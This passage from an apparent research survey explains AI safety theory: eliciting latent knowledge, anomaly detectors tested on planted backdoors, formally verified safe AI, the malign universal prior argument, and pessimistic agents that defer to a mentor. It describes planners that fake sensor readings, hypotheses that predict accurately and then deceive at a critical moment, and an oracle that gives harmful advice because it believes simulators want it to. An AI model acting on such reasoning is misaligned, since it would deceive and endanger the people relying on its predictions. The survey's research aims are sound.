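In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards solving the problem or clearly understand why it was hard. Nobody has published a solution that meets their standard, and much of the work since then has been on easier versions of it.

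In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that examined its internal activations. This is encouraging, but they knew the word and could easily check whether a method had worked, while people need the vault's reporter for the cases they can't check.

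*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. People using the model then ask it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The model might use information that none of its real evaluators had, or it might just imitate the best evaluator from its training. Its answers during training could look the same in both cases.

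ARC itself turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced with the same example of a diamond and cameras. The method aims to detect when a model makes a familiar prediction for an unusual reason. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If it predicts the same picture because a photograph of a diamond is there instead, the detector should flag the plan, even if nobody thought of photographs beforehand.

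This would be a very good solution, since it would not require a list of possible tricks. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers can't readily obtain models that reason deceptively, so they test detectors on backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately planted in a network. Success on backdoors may not carry over to a planner's own tricks. Even if it did, an unusual reason isn't necessarily harmful. The detector might flag the first use of a new camera, and it might miss the pantry door if the training recordings often showed crying fade behind closed doors.

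An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC has concentrated on the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does. One of its best results is a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, which is far from finding a diamond in a trained world model.

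Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes its plan as a bet that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first part is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A former ARC researcher is more pessimistic, and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical.

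### Building in the names

The alternative is to build a model whose variables have names from the start. The Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) does this with sentences, but only for knowledge the model can express in words. An older idea is to write part of the model by hand and learn the rest.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, defended this idea in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain. Holtman pointed out that engineers routinely combine written and learned parts. In a causal graph, each variable depends on others, and a programmer can write some of these dependencies by hand and let a learning algorithm fill in the rest. A guardrail cost could then refer to a variable the programmer had named "child".

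Byrnes replied that nobody can name in advance everything a robot will need to represent. The robot has to form new, unlabeled concepts when it enters new rooms or handles unfamiliar objects. It may also form its own concept of something the programmer did name, especially if the programmer's version leaves out much of what the robot has learned.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a handwritten variable $c$ for a child, which registers an upright figure under a metre tall. The toddler crawls, hides under blankets and cries when she is tired. The robot forms an unlabelled variable $u$ that captures all of this. Once it has done so, the handwritten variable may add nothing to its predictions:

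$$p(o_{t+1} \mid u_t, c_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid u_t, a_t)$$

Prediction training then does nothing to keep $c$ accurate. In a rollout, $u$ could correctly track the toddler into the pantry while $c$ indicated that there was no child in the house. The guardrail would miss the child because it reads $c$, even though it was working as designed.

Byrnes was most worried about a handwritten model of human beings. A robot might apply it to teddy bears and trade people's welfare against the bears'. Or the robot might form its own model of people, as it would for a complicated machine, and bypass the handwritten one that its designers had connected to its concern for human welfare.

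Holtman answered that Byrnes had the wrong kind of network in mind. In Holtman's designs, one variable may stand for an enormous part of the present or future world, and all the details are inside a learned function. In this report's notation, the hand-specified part might be just the arrangement

$$(z_t, a_t) \;\longrightarrow\; z_{t+1} \;\longrightarrow\; r_{t+1}$$

where the first arrow is a large learned predictor. The robot can learn about toddlers, blankets and new rooms inside that predictor without adding any variables to the diagram. Engineers can also change the diagram without understanding what the predictor has learned. For example, they could remove all rewards more than ten minutes ahead, so that the planner gains nothing from plans that pay off later.

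This is a good answer to the objection that handwritten structure can't scale, but it doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the toddler is still represented by some unlabelled part of $z_t$. Engineers can limit how far ahead the robot plans without finding that part, but they would have to find it to write a rule about her. Holtman said his aim was to make changes that work even when nobody can decode the learned functions. Byrnes had read Holtman's work on this and still didn't see how it dealt with his objection, and the exchange ended without agreement.

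### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to write both the world model and the safety rule in mathematics and then prove that the AI follows the rule. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) described this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. For a policy $\pi$ and a set of possible world models $\mathcal{M}$, the proof might establish that

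$$\Pr_M(\text{the specification is broken} \mid \pi) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

If this holds, the planner cannot find an exploit that breaks the specification more often than $\epsilon$ in any of these models, however long it searches. People can also check the proof without trusting the AI that produced it, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one.

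The main objection is that the proof covers only the models in $\mathcal{M}$, which may not accurately describe the kitchen where the robot acts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can't describe the physical world accurately or completely enough to get strong guarantees about complex systems. The model would have to include wet floors, worn grippers and unpredictable people. Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. For instance, a lift controller can assume that a passenger may press any button at any time. But if the kitchen model allows the toddler to run in any direction at any speed, standing still may be the only policy that can be proved safe.

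The specification also has a labelling problem. Suppose engineers write the rule "never close a door on a child" and prove that the robot's planner obeys it. The robot still has to learn from camera and microphone data when the variable "child" applies. If it fails to detect a toddler under a blanket, it can close the door on the toddler even though the proof is valid.

This makes the approach more promising for systems whose important variables engineers already measure, such as voltages in a power grid. Applying it to a household robot would be much harder, because so much depends on recognizing things that nobody has measured. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million to develop the idea. Under ARIA's 2024 plan, one group of researchers would create mathematical languages and tools for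 writing models and specifications, a second would train AI to help produce the models and proofs, and a third would try the method in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

### A world model that people can read

Thane Ruthenis wants an automatic process to write the model in a form that people can understand. His 2025 plan, *Research Agenda*, aims for a world model with no agent attached. People would read it as they would a very large computer program, and use what they learned to solve problems such as AI alignment.

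His main argument is about compression. The shortest complete description of a large and varied collection of data should state each repeated pattern only once. A description of a thousand kitchens would define "cup" once and refer back to it, instead of describing every cup from scratch. The search for short descriptions should therefore produce a hierarchy of concepts. In standard notation, the best model minimizes

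$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

where $L$ is the length of a description. A compressor might still find concepts that no human could follow, so Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. A neural network with a million weights of 16 bits each would then cost 16 million bits, while a 1,000-character definition would cost about 8,000. The process could still introduce unfamiliar concepts, but Ruthenis expects the cheapest definitions to build them up in small, readable steps.

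Short programs are often hard to read, though, because shortening a program can mean using one line for several unrelated purposes. Ruthenis expects some of this and thinks engineers could deal with it. His more basic assumption is that the world divides into concepts that people could learn. He points out that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, and argues that this works only because the world has that kind of structure.

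Christiano and colleagues worry most about the opposite case, in which a network's concepts are so messy that they have no short translation into human ones. The evidence from existing networks is mixed at best. In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that a readable world model would solve the vault problem, but he also discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model's stored facts to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model said the tower was in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If a network stores one fact in several unconnected places, finding the toddler in one of them may not be enough. Ruthenis suspects that more capable systems will have more unified world models.

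His plan is at an early stage. He thinks the theory of how to learn a high-level concept from its parts is well developed. He has only an informal account of how to recognize a known concept in new data, such as when the toddler appears from a different angle or under a blanket, and only preliminary ideas about how to sort raw data into examples of the same thing. Even so, he thinks the work could be done in three to five years, and he offers small rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw in the plan.

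Leaving out the agent would remove the planner that fakes the camera picture, but Ruthenis thinks the model might still be unsafe. He warns that any model powerful enough to be useful would be the product of very strong optimization and might contain simulated intelligences with goals of their own.

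## The universal prior: can the simplest hypotheses be hostile?

The most detailed version of Ruthenis's worry about simulated intelligences inside a world model comes from a debate about Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of predicting that considers every possible computer program. No computer can run it, but theorists study it because it rules out bad predictions caused by too little computing power or by a list of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. If a planner built on it can still go badly wrong, bigger networks and more recordings may not prevent that either.

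### Every program, weighted by its length

Suppose the kitchen robot's recordings form one long string of bits, $x$. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with $x$, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The total weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is a fixed programming language and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit, the method compares the weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the weight of those that continue with 1. This weighting is the universal prior, and it makes the old advice to prefer simple explanations precise. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter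 for another.

The method comes with a very strong guarantee. If the whole stream comes from a program of $K$ bits, the predictor makes at most $K$ errors, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note. A short argument shows why. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Whenever the predictor gets a bit wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that predicted the wrong bit, and those programs now drop out. After $E$ errors, the remaining weight is at most $2^{-E}$. The true program never drops out, and its weight is $2^{-K}$, so

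$$2^{-K} \le 2^{-E}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad E \le K$$

If a 700-bit program generates everything the robot will ever see and hear, the robot will mispredict at most 700 bits, even if it records for centuries.

AIXI is a planner built on this prior, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are environments $\nu$, programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI follows the policy

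$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu(\pi)$$

where $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI also makes few prediction errors in total, but only about the results of actions it takes. In general, it does not learn what would have happened if it had done something else.

### A prior that stops the agent from experimenting

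Leike and Hutter showed how badly this can turn out. Take any policy a computer could follow, such as staying on the charging dock forever. Let $\xi$ be the combined prediction of an ordinary universal prior. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the robot stays on the dock. The first time the robot leaves, its reward drops to zero and stays there. The new prior mixes the two:

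$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every program keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior, since it makes the agent follow whatever policy they chose.

No recording made on the dock can correct it. For any history $h$ in which the robot has stayed there, $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are equal, so the posterior weight of the punishing environment is

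$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot starts 99 per cent sure that leaving the dock means permanent punishment, and it is exactly as sure after a million frames because the history cancels out. The same problem arose with the unmarked valve beside the boiler, but the odds there were only 0.6 to 0.4.

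Suppose the robot expects a value of 0.05 from staying on the dock, because a quiet kitchen earns it a little reward. Leaving is worth nothing if $\nu$ is right and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of leaving is at most $0.01/1.01$, or just under 0.01. The robot therefore stays, even if tidying the kitchen would have earned it 0.9. It might leave if the expected value of staying fell below that bound.

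Since the policy was arbitrary, Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI performs almost the same as that policy in every environment. Another construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, uses a programming language that scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to lists of environments that don't contain the combined prediction $\xi$. It gives each environment a twin that punishes any deviation from the policy, and puts far more weight on the twin.

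The result shows that the usual reassurance about the choice of language fails for agents. A bad choice causes a pure predictor to make a fixed number of extra errors, but it can make AIXI lose almost all its reward, forever. This isn't evidence that real agents will freeze on their docks, because nobody would choose such a prior by accident. Leike and Hutter mention remedies that make the agent explore more, which would work in a game, but in a kitchen exploring could mean turning the valve. Pessimistic variants of AIXI deliberately build in a similar expectation of harm to keep an agent close to what a mentor would do.

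### Reasoners inside the short programs

Leike and Hutter deliberately built the punishing environment into their prior. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that hostile hypotheses would arise on their own under ordinary programming languages, and would probably have most of the weight whenever someone used the universal prior for an important decision. The posts in the debate that followed, collected in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, offer estimates and thought experiments rather than theorems.

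The first premise is that a program for a universe can be very short. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another 8 bytes, and a rule for reading output from one cell at regular intervals another 2. The total might be about 16 bytes, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000.

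The argument then assumes that if such a universe runs for long enough, reasoners with goals will probably evolve in it and spread. They may discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that programs for their universe have a lot of weight in the universal prior, and that their universe's output will affect anyone elsewhere who uses that prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to control that output.

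To do so, they have to guess where a program would read its output from, study our universe, work out what our camera will show, and write that there. Their program then predicts the camera images as well as an accurate description of our universe does. Then, at a moment they care about, they write something else. The kitchen robot, for example, would suddenly get a confident prediction that turning the valve shuts off the gas.

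The final premise is that this roundabout program can be shorter than the direct one. Xu illustrates this with a made-up version of Python in which programmers have to type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. The quoted code then runs as ordinary Python, without any safety features the made-up language has.

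An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe, one camera in it, and how the camera's readings become bits. The reasoners can skip much of that description by concentrating on cameras whose data are used in important decisions made with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that the choice of prior narrows the candidates by a factor of a million to a billion, and the importance of the decision by another factor of a thousand. The combined saving, about 30 to 40 bits, is known in this debate as the anthropic update.

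The table shows how the lengths might compare, in bits. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the program | Honest program | Program with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 | 400 |
| Where to read the output | 200 | 60 |
| The reasoners try this and pick our camera | – | 220 |
| Total | 700 | 680 |

The reasoners' program wins here by 20 bits. Nobody knows the true figures, and adding 30 bits to the 220 would reverse the result.

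### Why 20 bits could be enough

A hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than another starts with $2^{20}$ times the weight, or a little over a million times. As long as both predict every bit correctly, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 1, so after a decade of recordings the odds are still about a million to one in favour of the reasoners.

Then the robot considers turning the valve. The reasoners' hypothesis, which predicts a safe shut-off, has 99.9999 per cent of the weight that the two hypotheses share, so the planner turns the valve and gas flows into the room. The microphone picks up the hiss, which rules out the reasoners' hypothesis and leaves the honest one, and the robot predicts its kitchen perfectly from then on.

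The guarantee has held, since it allowed 700 errors and the robot has made only a few. It limits the number of errors, but not their timing or severity. Such a bound is fine for compressing video, where every wrong bit is equally harmful, but a planner can do irreversible damage because of one wrong prediction.

The hypothesis might not even drop out. If it had given a probability of 1 per cent to what happened, it would lose only a factor of 100 and still be about 10,000 times more likely than the honest one. After three such predictions, the odds would be roughly even.

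Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the first program contains only simple physics, and the reasoners who evolve there decide when to switch.

### Whether enough data would remove them

The guarantee implies that hostile influence eventually runs out. No computable program can outpredict the universal prior forever, so reasoners who keep making false predictions lose all their weight. Giving the predictor a huge amount of data before asking it anything important is still not a reliable safeguard, because a hostile hypothesis loses no weight relative to the correct one while its predictions are accurate, and nobody can compute how much data would be enough.

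Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives a better reason for hope. A complete hypothesis of this kind has to specify when the reasoners intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 can have descriptions under 10 bits, for example, which is about 0.1 per cent of a million frames. Easily described moments for an attack therefore become rarer, and the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a universe where anyone intervenes. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and that the risk is concentrated around important moments. That is a serious limitation, because an important moment often has a short description, such as "the first time the robot considers the valve".

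Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether the error bound helps at all. One defended a version of the method that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, so that a computer could in principle run it. This version has a similar error bound, which the commenter considered good enough. Another answered that a program with goals can wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps 400 dollars for a post explaining why the bound rules this out. The arithmetic of the valve supports the second commenter, at least for a single disastrous error.

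The guarantee also depends on the stream coming from a computable process. A robot's camera shows the results of its own actions, and AIXI chooses its actions by a method that no program can carry out. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, so realizability fails in the case that matters for planning. Some errors never show up in the data. If the gas collects in a cellar where the robot has no sensors, a false prediction about the cellar doesn't lower the hypothesis's probability.

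### Whether they could find the output

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues, against Christiano, that the reasoners can't know how to influence anything. They live in the program's working memory, and the program writes its output somewhere they can't observe. Suppose it has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and no experiment inside their universe would reduce it. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing a random number, so sensible reasoners would spend their resources on something else.

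Christiano replies in the same exchange that the honest program has a similar problem. A rule that happens to read the data from one particular camera on Earth has to be very complicated, because nobody built the camera to be easy for such a rule to find. The reasoners can build things that are easy to find, and can try many at once. He suggests messages written in star-sized clumps of matter, physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally, or a quadrillion cameras.

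They also don't need to be very committed. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that they make the attempt, that adds about 7 bits to the length of the hypothesis. Suppose their program is 1,000 times likelier than the honest one, and so has 99.9 per cent of the weight. If they were half as likely to try, it would still have 99.8 per cent.

The critic was also unconvinced that civilizations are the simplest way to get the anthropic update. A program could search directly for data streams that matter to somebody's decisions, and predict those. It would then contain nobody with a reason to deceive us. The critic tentatively estimated that this search is within 8 to 15 bits of a search for messages from reasoners, a factor of 256 to about 33,000, but neither side had a way to count the bits. Christiano's replies make the attack look possible, but they don't establish that it would dominate.

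Different civilizations would also want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that a hypothesis's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe could have most of the influence over any given decision.

### Whether they could afford the computation

The universal prior is uncomputable, and the reasoners live inside a computer program, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses the prior. The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* how they could then find out which predictions to falsify.

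The reasoners could instead study people who use a practical approximation, and predict how they would use it. But anyone who needs answers in a reasonable time will favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate galaxies for billions of years before it predicts a single camera frame is extremely slow. A practical method would give that program very little weight, so the reasoners could influence only the true universal prior, and they couldn't predict how people would use that.

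Simulation has a further problem when what they want to simulate contains their own universe. The copy always runs more slowly than the original, so by the time it reached the moment when somebody reads their output, that moment would be far in their own past.

One reply to nostalgebraist is that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of a government's ten expert advisers can guess what it looks for in an adviser without building a copy of it. Christiano similarly thinks of these universes as something a predictor reasons about, not something anybody literally runs. Xu adds that studying other universes takes a roughly fixed amount of effort, while the number of universes a civilization might influence is large.

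Another reply accepts most of the criticism but takes it to show that "the hypothetical is confused", not that the argument is wrong. The hypothetical depends on how anyone got access to an uncomputable prior and what sort of approximation they are using. This seems right. The argument is hardest to dismiss for the idealized method, which nobody can run, and it gets weaker as the method becomes more practical.

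### Whether the prior is simply right

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence, and applying it leads to the conclusion that we are probably in a simulation whose owners are about to intervene, then we should believe that too. On this view, the robot would be drawing a correct conclusion from its evidence, and nobody would be attacking it.

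Conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer is running it or that its observations come from a robot. Under its prior, they could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it assigns a low probability to receiving data from a machine that makes decisions. Under the hypothesis about reasoners, such data is expected, because the reasoners would only bother to simulate decision-makers. People know that anything drawing conclusions about a universe has to be part of it, so they would not count data from a decision-maker as evidence for simulators.

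Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God, which says that you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you. Most people can see that something is wrong with this argument, but Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than we do.

The obstacles he lists are still considerable. The reasoners' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care a lot about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with other civilizations that are trying to do the same. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

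Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the problem goes well beyond Solomonoff induction. She calls an agent Cartesian if its hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs, as though it were looking at the world from outside. Each of these hypotheses needs a bridge rule, which connects the laws of physics to what the agent's camera shows. Bridge rules are long, but those in hostile hypotheses are shorter because the simulators choose a viewpoint that is easy to specify.

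She illustrates this with a fable in which wizards summon a powerful being to save their world. The being soon knows how, but starts to wonder why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The best explanation it can find is that somebody is simulating its point of view to influence it, so it decides to do what the simulators want. A milkmaid would have much less reason to believe this, since nobody would bother to influence her. The being and the people it is supposed to help can therefore look at the same world and reach different conclusions.

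According to Kosoy, the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian agent, and enough intelligence to work out what kinds of civilization simple universes produce. In her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the whole universe and use no bridge rules. She expects this to remove the huge advantage of hostile hypotheses, although some hostile hypotheses would remain.

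This difference in weight can determine whether a safeguard works. Suppose the robot stops and asks a person whenever a hypothesis with at least a billionth of the weight predicts harm. If the honest hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its rival, it has about a millionth of the weight and can trigger the safeguard. If it is 40 bits longer, it has about a trillionth, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

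### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior has made this debate needlessly hard to follow. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines an honest superintelligent oracle that predicts the observable results of decisions. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with hostile aliens or of accepting the aliens' demands.

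The oracle predicts that recommending surrender will lead to approval, even though war would be the better choice by any normal calculation. It reasons that a civilization could easily simulate millions of oracles facing decisions like this, so it is probably in a simulation itself. The simulators' most likely purpose is to influence real oracles. The oracle estimates that the simulators have more in common with the aliens than with humans, so they will probably show it an approving president if it recommends surrender.

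Matolcsi blames this partly on the oracle and the people it advises having different evidence about simulations, but he thinks the main error is that people asked for the probability of an observation when they should have weighted each possibility by how much was at stake. Suppose there are 999 simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The oracle is right to assign a 99.9 per cent probability to being in a simulation, but when weighted by the stakes, the real case counts about 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together.

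This is close to the mistake in the SmartVault, where the planner optimized for a video that looked good instead of for keeping the diamond safe. Camera-based world models also predict observations, and none of those described so far weights its predictions by the stakes. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, because there are more ordinary reasons not to trust an oracle.

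### Attempts to make induction safe

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers what would happen if a predictor did take into account that it was a physical machine. It could then predict what will come next for the machines in the universe that have received exactly its inputs. This would deal with the unfair surprise that Wyeth describes. But aliens could build many such machines, feed them the same inputs, and then show them something else. If most machines with the robot's history were the aliens' copies, the predictor would predict whatever the aliens had chosen.

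A predictor that could recognize simulations wouldn't be safe either. Taylor points out that aliens who controlled many galaxies could build real planets like Earth, which she compares to zoos, and use tiny robots to change what happens on them at the right moment.

Taylor also considers giving more weight to machines whose decisions affect more of the universe, which resembles Matolcsi's remedy. A natural Earth has more influence than one in a zoo, so its machines would count for more. But somebody has to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor has learned anything about it. If the specification overrated some worthless region of space, the aliens could give their zoos access to that region. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about getting this right.

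A more practical approach is to penalize slow programs, as the speed prior does. In one common version, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit of length. A program that took $10^{60}$ steps to simulate a universe would receive a penalty of about 200 bits, so a quick model of the kitchen alone should get more weight. But the penalty applies equally to the accurate simulation of our own universe. A strict time limit would exclude the true program, and the predictor would have to rely on shortcuts.

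Taylor doubts that the speed prior is enough, because a hostile hypothesis can also take shortcuts. It might reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and what the zookeepers would want, and a program that does this could be both short and fast. A commenter questions this, since the program would still have to work out what the zookeepers would actually show.

### Whether trained networks have the same problem

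The arguments for and against this in trained networks are still mostly about what the networks could represent. Taylor notes that a sufficiently large convolutional network has the same weakness in principle as Solomonoff induction. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a few parameters can encode a rule like the Game of Life's and run it across a whole grid. Christiano has suggested that networks without shared weights are probably safe from this, because every step of computation needs its own parameters, and simulating a civilization would take a very large number of them.

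Dreamer's models would not get that protection, because the recurrent version reuses its weights at every time step and the transformer in Dreamer 4 reuses them across image patches and frames. But they are nowhere near capable enough to work out what civilizations in other universes want, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Training also adjusts one set of weights step by step rather than comparing all programs by length. Kosoy's argument is about much more capable systems. She thinks any powerful agent will need a preference for simple explanations, so neither neural networks nor a speed prior would be a reliable defence.

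To test anomaly detectors, researchers plant backdoors in networks, which then behave well until a particular trigger appears. These experiments show that networks can store such behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce it or that anything inside the network would choose when to misbehave.

The valve problem does not depend on aliens, however. With Solomonoff induction, a theorist can at least write down the weight of each hypothesis as $2^{-|p|}$. A trained network's design, random starting weights and training method together determine which prediction it makes about the valve, and an engineer who has only the recordings can't tell whether that prediction is right.

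## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world and defer to a mentor

A robot that can't learn from its recordings what the valve does could assume the worse possibility, or leave the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does both. Like AIXI, it needs far more computing power than anyone has. They proved that, with suitable settings, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody has described that event to it.

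### The worst case among the likely hypotheses

Before each action, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. Starting from the top, it keeps them until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which its designers choose. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the set it keeps, the agent follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_t)$$

where $V_\nu^\pi(h_t)$ is the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under hypothesis $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less. It judges every policy by its result under whichever of the kept hypotheses is worst for that policy.

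Suppose plan X is to turn the valve and clean behind the boiler, and plan Y is to clean around it. Under one hypothesis, which has 99 per cent of the weight, turning the valve shuts off the gas and plan X scores 10. Under the other, which has 1 per cent, turning the valve lets gas into the room and plan X scores −100. Plan Y scores 8 under both.

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
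| Average over both hypotheses | 8.9 | 8 | X |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 | 10 | 8 | X |
| Worst case, β = 0.995 | −100 | 8 | Y |

With $\beta = 0.95$, the likelier hypothesis fills the quota by itself, so the agent ignores the gas leak. It would choose plan X even if the leak scored minus a million, but an averaging agent would not. Pessimism therefore makes an agent more careful only about risks likely enough to stay in the set.

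Hostile hypotheses make this worse. If one had a million times the weight of the honest hypothesis, as in the example with reasoners in a simulated universe, an agent with $\beta = 0.995$ would discard the honest one and would need a $\beta$ of at least about 0.999999 to keep it. But an agent that planned for the worst conceivable world would rule out nearly every action, and Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

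### When the agent hands over

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, because the worst case is usually bad, but it still needs some way to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from anything it has seen which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions or help.

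Cohen and Hutter's agent gets help from a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that its designers already trust. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a related agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. Neither agent needs its mentor to be an expert.

The agent decides when to ask by making a rough guess at what the mentor could achieve. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value $V_{\text{mentor}}$ of following that policy in that world. It compares this with $V_{\text{worst}}$, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and hands over if

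$$V_{\text{mentor}} > V_{\text{worst}} + Z \qquad \text{or} \qquad V_{\text{worst}} = 0$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. Rewards in the formal version lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's plan has a worst-case value of 0.3 and the mentor could get 0.8 in the sampled world, the agent asks whenever $Z$ is below 0.5, which is 25 per cent of the time. The second condition makes it ask whenever all its own plans could end in total failure.

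Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. If the mentor could keep earning clearly more reward, the agent would keep deferring to the mentor and observing the results. Its leading hypotheses would then come to predict those results correctly, so the worst-case value of acting like the mentor would rise to nearly its true value. The agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value, so its own plan must be at least that good.

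Both results assume realizability for the world and the mentor's policy, and neither gives a timescale. Plaut and colleagues point out another weakness in comparisons of this kind, which start from the agent's current situation. An agent that has burned down the kitchen still matches its mentor if the mentor couldn't do any better from that point. Preventing the fire therefore depends on the safety result.

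### Never the first to cause an event

An event $E$ can be any set of histories that end in an action, such as those in which the robot closes the pantry door after the toddler has crawled in. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent will never cause $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that causes it, or it never happens. Here $\mu$ is the true world, $w(\mu)$ is its prior weight, and $c_E$ is smaller for events that are more complicated to describe.

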